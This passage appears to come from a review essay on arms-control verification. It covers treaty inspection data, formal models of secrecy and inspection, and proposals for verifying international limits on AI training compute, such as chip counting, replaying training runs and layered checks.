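Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones. Large exceptions included the Biological Weapons Convention, which scored low, and Open Skies, which scored above the high-risk average. Miars and colleagues conclude that politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The two superpowers had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other, a condition that is rare in multilateral talks.

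Symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because the Iran deal ranked fourth even though it subjected only Iran to nuclear inspections. The three highest-scoring treaties are also closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because they involve the same two rivals and New START's negotiators borrowed heavily from START I.

The scores depend on judgements about which features to count and how to weight them. The Antarctic Treaty gives its main members the right to inspect any station on the continent at any time, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, yet the convention scores slightly higher. A reader who cared mainly about access would rank the Antarctic Treaty higher. The team sensibly built a tool that lets users change the weights and see how the rankings change, but users can't reweight features that nobody scored, such as whether anyone has ever used an inspection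 right.

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined who carries out the checks in 31 agreements, which it divided into 99 verification mechanisms. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%). In multilateral agreements, the parties did so in 53% of mechanisms, while bodies created by the treaty handled 26% and existing outside bodies handled 21%.

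The team calls the number of parties the dominant predictor of who inspects, which is unsurprising because two governments that sign a treaty have little reason to set up an international agency. International bodies ran only 21% of all the mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 that allowed challenge inspections. Their inspectors also tended to have access to whole areas, while rivals who inspected each other concentrated on particular items, such as missiles. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an inspector's credibility matters most when relations are hostile. That is plausible, because an accused government may find it easier to admit an international official than an inspector from the government accusing it. But the 13 mechanisms were counted for what the agreements allow, whether or not anyone has used them. The best-known, the challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention,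 has never been used.

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether demanding verification discourages governments from ratifying agreements. It measured the share of countries that signed each agreement but didn't ratify it. That share had no statistically significant link to the number of verification mechanisms, and if anything it was slightly smaller where there were more of them. This offers some reassurance to negotiators who fear that inspections will deter countries from joining, but it applies only to countries that had already signed. The draft biological protocol, which the United States rejected partly because of its inspections, never reached that stage. The researchers think domestic politics explains most of the gap between signing and ratifying, but they base this on individual cases and earlier research because the database has nothing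 on domestic politics.

### What signed agreements leave out

All these researchers start from signed agreements, so the Uppsala data omit hidden programmes that led to no agreement, such as Syria's reactor. Vaynman improves on this by including pairs of states without an agreement, but the data on those pairs don't record whether either state was hiding weapons work or whether anyone had detected it.

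Lists of agreements can also miss access that inspectors gained without a new agreement, as in the IAEA's investigations in South Africa and Egypt. Such lists don't measure how much access inspectors get after a country signs. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, counts as one agreement whether or not Syria answers the inspectors' questions.

A direct test of the claim about secrecy would start from countries instead. For each country able to build a given weapon, researchers would record for each year whether it was running an undeclared programme, whether outsiders suspected or exposed it, and who then demanded access. They would also record what access inspectors got, whether it included the kind of site the country had hidden, and how many years it lasted. The entry for South Africa would show that its preparations for a nuclear test were exposed in 1977 and that it admitted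 inspectors in 1991. The corresponding years for Iran would be 2002 and 2003. In Iraq, inspectors arrived before the exposure.

Researchers would need the same details for countries that nobody exposed, to see how often inspectors gained access anyway. They would also have to record other possible causes of access, such as a new government, a lost war, sanctions or a powerful ally. Ideally, the people who judged how serious an exposure was would not know what happened afterwards, since they might otherwise call it serious because inspectors followed.

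Such a dataset would still be small, since only around thirty countries have ever seriously explored nuclear weapons. If inspectors gained wider access in 12 of 20 cases with exposure and in 6 of 20 without it, access would be twice as common after exposure, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. Including chemical and biological programmes would add cases, but it would also mix weapons that differ greatly in how easily inspectors can find them.

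Some secret programmes would be missing even from this dataset. Researchers could learn about a few from archives and from governments that disclosed their predecessors' work, as Romania's did after 1989. They would find out least about countries where the same people, or their heirs, are still in power.

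## What formal models say about secrecy, inspection and force

Formal models don't depend on surviving records, so they can cover secret programmes that nobody ever found. Coe and Vaynman interpret Iraq's obstruction using a model they built to explain, more generally, why two rivals rarely agree to arm less. Arming is expensive, so both could gain from such an agreement by sharing the savings.

Coe and Vaynman argue that a government can always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect, and they try to explain why governments so often refuse. States' failure to agree on arms control is usually explained by each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because it doesn't explain why governments refuse inspection.

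### A bargain between two states

The model has two states, a builder that could develop a new weapon and a rival that wants to prevent that. They also dispute something worth one point per period, such as the revenue from a border province.

At the start of a period, the rival either takes a costly action against the builder, which ends the game, or proposes a way to divide the point. The costly action could be an invasion, air strikes, support for a coup, sanctions or an arms build-up. Coe and Vaynman treat these alike because all are expensive and protect the rival's position. If the rival makes an offer, the builder chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.

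A builder that accepts a deal can still secretly try to arm. If it succeeds, everyone finds out at once, because the builder wants to use its new weapon as leverage. If it fails, the rival may or may not detect the attempt before the next period begins. In the model, the rival never gets a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say occasional false alarms would make little difference, but frequent ones would make deals harder to keep because honest states would sometimes be punished.

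Without a deal, the builder arms and stays closed, and the rival either fights or tolerates the arming. The builder stays closed because openness would help the rival in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out in an appendix that this secrecy does not hide the builder's intentions, because the rival already expects it to arm.

### Deals without inspectors

Under a deal, the rival makes more generous offers and the builder agrees not to arm. If the rival has only satellites, spies and other means that need no cooperation, such a deal is possible when

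δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- δ is how much a point in the next period is worth today.
- λ is the chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the rival detects a failed attempt while the builder is closed.
- S is the total that the two states save by keeping the deal instead of letting it collapse.
- k is the cost of one attempt to arm.
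- W is the builder's value from conflict once it has the weapon.
- V is the builder's value if the deal collapses.

The left side is the reward the builder can expect to lose, either because the weapon works and the rival sees it, or because the attempt fails and the rival detects it. The right side is the builder's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost.

Suppose δ is 0.95, so one point per period forever is worth 20 points today. An immediate conflict would destroy 2 of those points and leave the rival with 13 and the builder with 5. A newly armed builder would get 11 points from conflict. So S is 2 and W − V is 6. If λ is 0.1 and k is 0.05, the right side is 0.52 and the left side is 0.19 + 1.71τ. The rival therefore needs at least a 19% chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If satellites give it only a 10% chance, the builder gains by cheating and no deal is possible.

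The required detection rate depends heavily on the builder's speed. If the builder's chance of success doubled to 20% per period, the rival would need to detect 47% of failed attempts. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a state skilled in nuclear technology needs closer monitoring than a beginner. They also expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power less under the limit.

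### When inspectors learn too much

If satellites aren't good enough, the builder can raise the chance of detection by admitting inspectors. But inspectors may also see that the builder's bases are poorly guarded or that it has little ammunition, which would make an attack more attractive to the rival.

A deal with inspectors therefore has to meet two conditions. The first is the earlier inequality with the higher chance of detection, and with S and V adjusted because the rival might attack while the builder is still open. The second is

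1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here X is the rival's value from attacking an open builder, and V is still 5. The 1 on the left is the current period's point, which the two states have already divided. The rest of the left side is what the rival could get by attacking in the next period plus what the builder could get by shutting out the inspectors and trying to arm. If the total exceeds everything there is to divide, no offer can satisfy both states, and at least one of them will break the deal.

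In the example, the condition holds if X is at most about 14.45. The table compares three levels of access, assuming the builder loses one point for every point the rival gains from what inspectors learn.

| Access | Chance of detection | Chance needed | Rival's value from attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 10% | 19% | 13 | No deal, because the builder would cheat |
| Visits to declared plants | 30% | 25% | 14 | Deal possible |
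| Visits anywhere | 60% | 30% | 15 | No deal, because inspectors reveal too much |

Inspectors with unrestricted access would be the most likely to catch cheating, but what they learned would also make it too tempting for the rival to attack the inspected state. The rival could promise not to use this information, but nothing would enforce that promise. This is the transparency–security trade-off, and Coe and Vaynman show that it still applies when both sides can arm and inspect each other.

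Coe and Vaynman find that if inspectors revealed nothing that would be useful in a conflict, a deal would always be possible, however decisive the new weapon. But they assume the builder has only a small chance of completing the weapon in any one period. In the example, if that chance rose above about a third, even certain detection would not deter the builder, since the weapon might be ready before the rival could react.

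How much inspectors learn by accident depends on what else is at the site. Checking a ban on making bomb material requires visits to a few large plants, but checking a ban on turning existing material into bombs might require visits to many military bases, because that work is small in scale and easy to disguise as tests of ordinary explosives. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be safer for a country that has a free press and whose relevant sites belong to civilian companies, because much of what inspectors might see there is already public.

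A neutral inspector could in principle limit its reports to whether the builder had complied. But both states would have to believe that the inspector was impartial and that the other side had not infiltrated its staff. Iraq had good reason to suspect such infiltration.

### Warships, aircraft and empty cupboards

Coe and Vaynman test the model partly on the interwar years. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships but provided for no inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that there could be "no real doubt" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. A navy might have hidden a little extra tonnage, but not enough to matter.

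The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Conscription meant that almost any young man could quickly become a soldier, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have coped with this. Allied teams had checked Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and even the French, who tended to be strict with Germany, admitted that the system had worked.

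Britain refused similar inspections at home. The Admiralty warned that inspections would reveal that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. So states reached no agreement on land or air forces, although the naval treaties limited the building of large warships until the mid-1930s.

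These were internal documents, so they are good evidence that officials took the trade-off seriously. Coe and Vaynman also looked for signs that governments had simply tried to limit offensive weapons and allow defensive ones, and found little. But Britain's fear doesn't quite match their model. Ministers were less afraid of being attacked by the inspecting side than of losing France's confidence if it saw that Britain could not keep its promise, in the Locarno treaty of 1925, to help defend France against Germany.

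Coe and Vaynman argue that talks on the INF Treaty failed in the early 1980s because both sides thought inspections would reveal too much, and succeeded later because new procedures were devised and both sides reconsidered the danger. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. This raises another difficulty, because if leaders can revise their view of the danger this much, researchers may be tempted to call the trade-off severe whenever talks fail. Coe and Vaynman rely on memoirs and Politburo records to avoid this.

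They add that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't mean the trade-off caused 40% of the world's arming.

### Which technologies can inspectors handle?

Vaynman and Volpe extend the argument to technology. They ask how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. They also ask how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Wider use means an inspector is likely to find more unrelated secrets nearby.

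They apply these two questions to 24 kinds of weapon and weapon carrier. Some changed category over time, which gives 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft. Agreements rely on intelligence or restricted visits |
| Military use is hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology. Governments may accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and spacecraft since 1970. Almost no agreements |

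Nuclear plants are hard to interpret from outside, but inspectors who enter them learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear technology, but they raised no wider military concerns. They also saw that inspections could reassure the Soviet Union and give it less reason to attack.

Both problems arose in talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, which the superpowers held three times between 1978 and 1989 without reaching agreement. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States said the Shuttle was civilian but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. By then satellites served so many military and commercial purposes that American officials thought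 inspections would reveal too much.

Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. Only five of their cases fall into it, and one of them, biotechnology, produced a treaty, though one without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe also judged both how distinguishable each technology was and why talks about it failed, so their expectations may have influenced their coding.

A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972. Two papers that Vaynman co-wrote explain the later success differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the missiles, which by then stood in silos and no longer shared launch pads with space rockets. Both changes probably helped, but two negotiations are too few to show how much each one mattered.

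Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because they think military systems will look like civilian ones unless inspectors can examine their inner workings, and that governments will refuse such access because AI will be part of so many other systems. They suggest that governments regulate what others do with AI instead of which systems they have, although this means responding only after the harm is done. A limit on very large training runs might be easier to check than the military uses they consider, because it would apply to a small number of big data centres whatever the model was for. Their history of missiles and spacecraft also shows that a technology can change category.

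### Why a state may prefer doubt

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the state building arms hides its weaknesses so that its rival can't exploit them. Baliga and Sjöström (2008) find in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* that a weak state can also gain by leaving others unsure whether it is armed, and that this uncertainty can reduce the spread of weapons.

In the model, a big power decides whether to attack a small one. The big power may be a dove, which never attacks, a hawk, which always does, or an opportunist. An opportunist attacks if it knows the small power is unarmed, but leaves an armed one alone unless it thinks that state might, for example, share its weapons with terrorists. The small power doesn't know which type it faces.

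Suppose there is a 50% chance that the big power is a dove, a 40% chance that it is an opportunist and a 10% chance that it is a hawk. If inspectors always reveal whether the small power is armed, it has a 50% chance of being attacked when unarmed and only 10% when armed, which gives it a strong reason to arm. Without inspectors, the big power doesn't know whether the small power is armed, so the chance of attack is the same either way. Weapons would still help the small power defend itself, but it gains less from building them than it would with inspectors.

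In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a state's refusal to admit inspectors is little evidence of whether it is armed, because armed and unarmed states both refuse. An armed state also has a reason to stay silent, because if it revealed its weapons, the big power might decide that it was one of the dangerous states and attack. In many other models of disclosure, observers take silence as a sign of the worst, so everyone with something better to show reveals it, and eventually only the worst case stays silent.

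In one version, the big power can first send a tough or a conciliatory message. Only opportunists send the tough one, because they need to know whether the small state is armed, while doves and hawks have already decided what to do. The tough message brings inspectors, but it also makes the small state more likely to arm before they arrive.

This result holds only under certain conditions. If weapons are so expensive that a small state would not build them even with inspectors present, the big power gains nothing by allowing doubt. Doubt can also lead an opportunist to attack a state that turns out to be armed. Baliga and Sjöström's first example was Saddam Hussein's supposed bluff about his weapons, but Israel's refusal to say whether it has nuclear weapons is a better one.

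*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) models a state with one adversary that would attack it if it were weak and another that would attack it for becoming strong. Revealing whether it is weak or strong would provoke one of them, so under some conditions the state does best to keep its strength ambiguous.

### Attack on suspicion and the cost of speaking up

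Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study preventive war, which a state starts to stop another from becoming stronger. In their model, if other states can see a decision to arm, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming and peace lasts. If the decision is hidden, the state may be tempted to present its rivals with a finished weapon. The rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

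Suppose a government would lose 3 points by attacking and 10 by facing a newly armed enemy. It would do better to attack if it thought the chance of a secret programme was above 30%, so it might attack even when it thought there was probably no programme. A thorough enough inspection could prevent this war. If the government's estimate began at 50% and inspectors found nothing, the estimate would fall by an amount that depended on how often they would detect a real programme. If they would detect one half the time, it would fall to 33% and the government would still attack. If they would detect one 60% of the time, it would fall to 29%, which is low enough to prevent the attack.

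According to Coe and Vaynman, Debs and Monteiro doubt that inspectors in Iraq could ever have proved a negative. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors, with permanent access everywhere, could have satisfied the United States, and that the Iraq Survey Group managed such a search after the invasion. This shows that the search was technically possible, but it took place after Saddam's government had fallen, and he feared that so much openness would bring his government down.

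Baliga and Sjöström think openness can encourage a state to arm, while Debs and Monteiro think it keeps the peace. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about what the stronger state wants. If the stronger state wants only to prevent a new weapon, the weaker state can reassure it by showing that it has none, but if the stronger state would take advantage of weakness, showing this invites an attack. A government deciding whether to admit inspectors may not know which kind of opponent it has.

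These models barely address what a government does with evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman describe work by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on the disclosure dilemma. Publishing evidence of cheating may make further cheating harder to detect. If a government releases a satellite photograph of a hidden plant, for example, the cheater may build the next one underground. Publicity can also make other countries less willing to comply, since they may see little reason to keep rules that others break.

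This may help explain why Western governments at first kept secret what they knew about Fordow and the Soviet biological programme. An international agency can ease the problem by examining evidence in confidence, as the IAEA's Board did in the North Korean case.

### From secrecy to lasting access

The models support the claim that secrecy leads to suspicion, but they make it less certain that a secret builder will be exposed. In the worked example, the rival has a 10% chance of detecting each failed attempt to build the weapon. A builder that keeps trying has a 53% chance of finishing before it is caught. If the chance of detection is 30%, the builder's chance falls to 27%. The rival might suspect the builder from the start and still have no evidence to show anyone else.

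The models give less support to the claim that exposure leads to a demand for access. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state caught cheating loses the deal and may face war or sanctions, but the model doesn't require it to admit inspectors afterwards. In Debs and Monteiro's model, governments may attack before anything has been exposed, and in Carnegie and Carson's, they may keep what they know to themselves. Inspection is most likely when satellites and spies can't provide enough reassurance and inspectors can do so without learning too much else. Secrecy can bring about the first condition but doesn't help with the second, which is harder to meet when a state keeps all its secrets in one place.

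In Coe and Vaynman's model, neither side has a reason to leave an inspection deal that meets both of their conditions, so inspectors can keep their access indefinitely. But the model holds its parameters constant over time. If the builder gets faster at arming, or the rival finds an easier way to attack, the same inspections may no longer suit both sides. The model leaves out elections and changes of leader, so it can't explain why the United States left the Iran deal in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

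### When the builder is a company

Several of these assumptions fail if the secretive party is a company under a government's law. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the builder chooses whether to admit inspectors and can expel them later. A legislature can take that choice away by giving officials the right to enter a company's premises, read its records and punish refusal. The company must comply even if the law leaves it worse off, so the condition that no state will accept a bad deal no longer applies. The company may still lobby against the law or move its work abroad.

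A government can also bind itself in ways that rival states can't. If an inspector passes a company's training methods to a competitor, a court can punish the inspector. The prospect of punishment eases the trade-off, although punishment won't undo a leak. This protection is weaker if the data centre also does military work, because inspectors would then be close to state secrets too.

The model treats the builder as a single actor, but an engineer who disagrees with a company's decisions may tell a regulator or a journalist. States have defectors as well, but defectors usually risk more than their jobs. Laws that protect employees who report could therefore raise the chance of detection without on-site inspections.

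On the other hand, a company may be harder to catch than a state after it succeeds. In the formal model, a newly armed state reveals its weapon to win concessions, but a company with a powerful new AI system might prefer to use it secretly for research or trading.

The two states in the formal model want opposite things, but a government may want its companies to succeed because it taxes them, buys from them and hopes they will stay ahead of foreign competitors. It might demand to see a company's most capable AI models and then help keep them secret from everyone else. It could also refuse foreign inspectors for the same reasons as any other country.

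## How inspection might be carried over to AI development

Most work on inspecting AI projects builds on Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification. Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with enough preparation, governments could verify rules on large AI projects about as well as they had verified successful nuclear agreements. Researchers would need to develop secure, affordable ways to check what chips had been doing without exposing private information. Governments would need to set up a first inspection system, however incomplete, with rules that let them close its gaps quickly if they later wanted to. Later designs have made more progress on the technical methods for checking chips than on the political work of setting up inspections.

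*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that AI researchers often borrow from two nuclear systems without distinguishing them. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear industry stays civilian, while arms-control inspectors check whether rival governments are keeping an agreement. An AI agreement between the United States and China would probably need elements of both. Each government would have to find out what companies on its territory were doing, then convince the other that it was telling the truth about it.

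### A declared training run

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, outlines an agreement between the United States and China in War on the Rocks. Each government would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and ensure that monitors could follow it. Large runs would remain legal, so each side would gain only a warning of what the other was building. Daley thinks both might accept this if neither expected a small lead to last.

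Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and an American company declares a run on 10,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the company gets 40% of that. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, which gives

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

The same run would take 300 days with 1,000 chips. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has and how long they have been running can therefore estimate the most compute the company could have used.

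Inspectors would first count the chips and compare the total with the manufacturer's sales records. If they counted 10,000 chips but the manufacturer had sold the company 12,000, they would ask about the missing 2,000, which could reach the threshold by themselves in 150 days. Cameras and seals would show whether any chips left the building between visits.

The inspectors would then check how the chips had been used. Ten thousand chips running for thirty days provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator's records should account for nearly all of them. If 5% were missing from the records, a hidden run could use about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a month and would take 20 months to reach a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It would reach a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> in only two months, so a lower threshold requires more accurate records.

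The records could also be false. To check them, inspectors could repeat short stretches of the training run, starting from the copies of the model's weights that a company normally saves during training. If the company divided the run into 10,000 stretches and falsified 5% of them, a random sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including a false one. Repeating those 50 would take 1,000 chips about a day and a half. But whoever controlled those chips could copy the weights, so both governments would have to trust the data centre that housed them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

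Timing matters more in AI inspections than it usually does in nuclear ones. Daley argues that if inspectors discover an illegal training run after the company has finished the model and copied it, their finding is informative but too late to serve as a warning. He wants chip records to arrive during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious records, and penalties that start small, such as extra inspections.

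### Which IAEA tools carry over

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme. Krawec considered how each tool might apply to model development and to compute, and assessed its technical difficulty, whether it needed cooperation between countries, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could be ready.

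The IAEA's database of public information transfers best to AI development. It collects items such as news reports, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, tags them by country and facility, and uses AI to rank them by relevance. Analysts then correct the tags. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission, covering model releases, patents and chip shipments, so Krawec rates its feasibility as high.

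Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can send the IAEA more information than their agreements require, such as extra trade data. AI developers already publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. They could add reports of misuse, or the full results of testers' attempts to make a model misbehave. Such reporting depends on developers' goodwill, although Krawec suggests the threat of legislation may encourage it.

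The obvious counterpart to the itemised list of nuclear material at each facility is a confidential list of a data centre's chips and other hardware. Krawec rates this option low, however, because no international body can make companies submit such a list. Many other IAEA tools depend on measuring nuclear material, and some have no real equivalent for AI. For example, a finished computation, unlike uranium enrichment, leaves no residue for inspectors to sample.

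Krawec's ratings measure how easily people could introduce tools, not how well the tools would catch cheating, and those that are easier to introduce are often worse at catching it. Developers can keep what they want to hide out of both public databases and voluntary reports. Public sources can still expose mistakes, as when published papers led the IAEA to undeclared work in Egypt, but the hardware list would give inspectors a much better starting point.

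### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper led by Baker, breaks the inspector's task into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that declared models came from the declared training, and that they have the properties the rules require. They also have to account for the rest of the computing in known data centres and make sure nobody is hiding other large collections of chips.

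The paper proposes six layers of verification, three technical and three human. Chips could keep secure records of their own work. Outside devices could copy the data passing between chips, or measure signs of activity such as power use, and check whether the data or measurements match the declared work. The human layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could verify compliance without the others.

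If a violation escaped each of the six layers half the time, and the layers were independent, it would escape all of them one time in 64. But layers can fail together. If the three technical layers always failed together because of one technical flaw, and the three human layers always failed together because of one group of loyal employees, the six would catch no more than two independent layers would, and the violation would escape one time in four. The paper calls its layers "largely independent". People can test that claim only by trying to defeat several layers at once.

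The main disagreement over readiness is about how much to wait for. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, but argued that inspectors inside data centres could do much of the verification in the meantime. For instance, engineers could check where a chip is by having it reply to signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a hundredth of a second would place the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But someone who stole the chip's secret key could fake its replies from elsewhere. An inspector who counts the chips and installs a camera avoids this problem.

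Physical access could also allow simpler restrictions on what chips can do. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to anything outside. An answer to a user may be only a few kilobytes, while groups of chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data. The group could therefore answer users but could not usefully join a large training run, and inspectors would not have to read the code it runs.

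| Method | What it could check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, installing cameras | Whether declared chips stay in place | Usable now, if the host admits inspectors |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any claim that staff know about | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Satellite images and public records | Large sites, purchases and announcements | Usable now, but incomplete |
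| Repeating parts of a declared run | Whether training happened as declared | Needs trusted data centres and better tests for faked records |
| Network and power monitors | Unexplained work at known sites | Needs devices that both sides have tested |
| Secure records on the chip | Detailed use of each chip | Some features exist, but a state could probably defeat them |

These ratings come from research published in 2024 and 2025, but more recent work suggests that the technical methods are still unfinished. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommended that the United States speed up the development of verification technology (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). That November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers wrote that the available methods varied in maturity and needed more research and testing (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier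 AI*).

Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement and will let inspectors in. But letting foreigners walk through a data centre reveals more than reading a sealed device does, so the methods that are ready now are also among the hardest for a rival to accept. Better devices could therefore make an agreement both more likely and easier to check.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

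Daley's agreement lets development continue, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would stop it. The institute fears that AI much more capable than humans at every mental task could cause human extinction, and it wants a halt, possibly lasting decades, until researchers know how to make such systems safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the halt worldwide.

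The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train by the draft's estimate, so the ban would cover any new model trained on that scale. The coalition would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025.

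At 40% utilisation, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach the banned level, but only 18 days to reach the level that requires approval. A cluster of 10,000 chips could reach the banned level in three days. Inspectors who visited such a cluster once a month could miss an entire illegal run, which helps explain why the draft gives them continuing physical access at first. Later, tamper-resistant features in the chips would take over some of the monitoring.

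The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms could keep improving AI even if no one used more compute. Coalition authorities would check compliance mainly through interviews and whistleblowers. The research restrictions would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a small team can develop a new training method and test it on modest equipment, and outsiders may disagree about whether its work falls under the ban. Biological weapons pose a similar problem, since permitted and forbidden research can use the same laboratory.

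The institute acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and that the United States would give up its lead in AI under it. The draft still shows what a strict agreement would involve. It sets low thresholds because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and this brings far more chips, sites and researchers under inspection.

### Chips, centrifuges and fissile material

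AI chips have more in common with centrifuges than with enriched uranium, since chips and centrifuges are both machines whose number and running time limit how much they can produce. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often treat chips as the equivalent of enriched uranium because both are scarce and difficult to make. The 2015 Iran deal made use of the limits on centrifuge output when it let inspectors monitor the manufacture of centrifuge parts for twenty years.

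Chip manufacture would be easier to monitor in some ways. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Nobody could set up an advanced chip factory as discreetly as Iraq and Iran built centrifuges in workshops. This is partly why Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. But companies have already bought huge numbers of chips, and inspectors would have to work out where those went, much as the IAEA had to reconstruct South Africa's past uranium production.

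Power use gives inspectors limited evidence of AI training. A cluster of 10,000 chips, with its cooling, might draw about 15 megawatts. Ordinary data centres draw as much, so inspectors could use electricity bills to find buildings worth asking about, but not to identify a training run. The largest AI sites are much easier to spot.

The comparison fails most clearly for the weights, which the chips produce. A model with a trillion weights takes up around two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An inventory would not reveal that someone had copied the weights, because the original would still be there, whereas stealing 25 kilograms of enriched uranium leaves the plant's stock short by that amount. Thieves would still need many chips to run a large model for millions of users, so chip controls keep some value after a leak.

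Negotiators would also have to keep lowering the compute threshold, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The amount of enriched uranium in a simple bomb, by contrast, has not changed much since 1945. If the compute requirement halved every year, a model that needs 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today would need an eighth of that in three years, and 1,000 chips that take 300 days to train it today would take about 38. Each reduction in the threshold would cover more companies that had nothing to do with the original danger.

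Models can also improve after the main training run. Some become more capable when they spend longer on each problem, which uses compute that a limit on training does not count. Daley considers a training threshold a useful warning sign for now, but thinks the agreement would have to change what it monitors as the technology changes.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, points out that the same chips can train a medical model or help to build a cyberweapon. Finding sarin in a warehouse is strong evidence of a weapon, but an AI inspector may have to judge whether a model's abilities are dangerous, and the tests for that are still crude.

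The comparison with nuclear technology is therefore a better argument for an agreement to count hardware and give warning of large projects than for one to cap what AI can do. Even the first kind would need regular revision.

### When better monitoring looks like better spying

Daley's main argument is that better monitoring can make an AI agreement harder to reach. He starts from the transparency–security trade-off and adds the effect of AI on the inspectors' own tools. Suppose a monitor reports only whether a data centre is training a large model on a given day. One report reveals little, but a year of reports would show how often a laboratory starts a run, how long its chips stand idle and perhaps how often its experiments fail. A rival could combine this with satellite images, job advertisements and chip purchases. The laboratory also has to worry about what future AI systems might infer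 from the stored records.

A government that fears spying will share less, which leaves the other side less certain that the government is complying. Sceptics on the other side then demand more access before they will support the agreement, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Daley thinks technical progress can speed up this cycle, because a tool that is better at spotting violations is usually better at finding secrets too.

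Doubts about verification can also be useful to an agreement's opponents. During the test-ban debates, scientists showed that an explosion in a large enough underground cavity would produce weaker seismic signals. The effect was real, but its importance depended on the local rock and on whether anyone could dig the cavity unnoticed. Opponents could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and call a ban unverifiable. Daley expects similar arguments over the size of hidden training run that inspectors must be able to detect.

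His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected side check what the system collected, kept and passed on. OPCW inspectors already do this on a small scale when they set their instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty. For AI, researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

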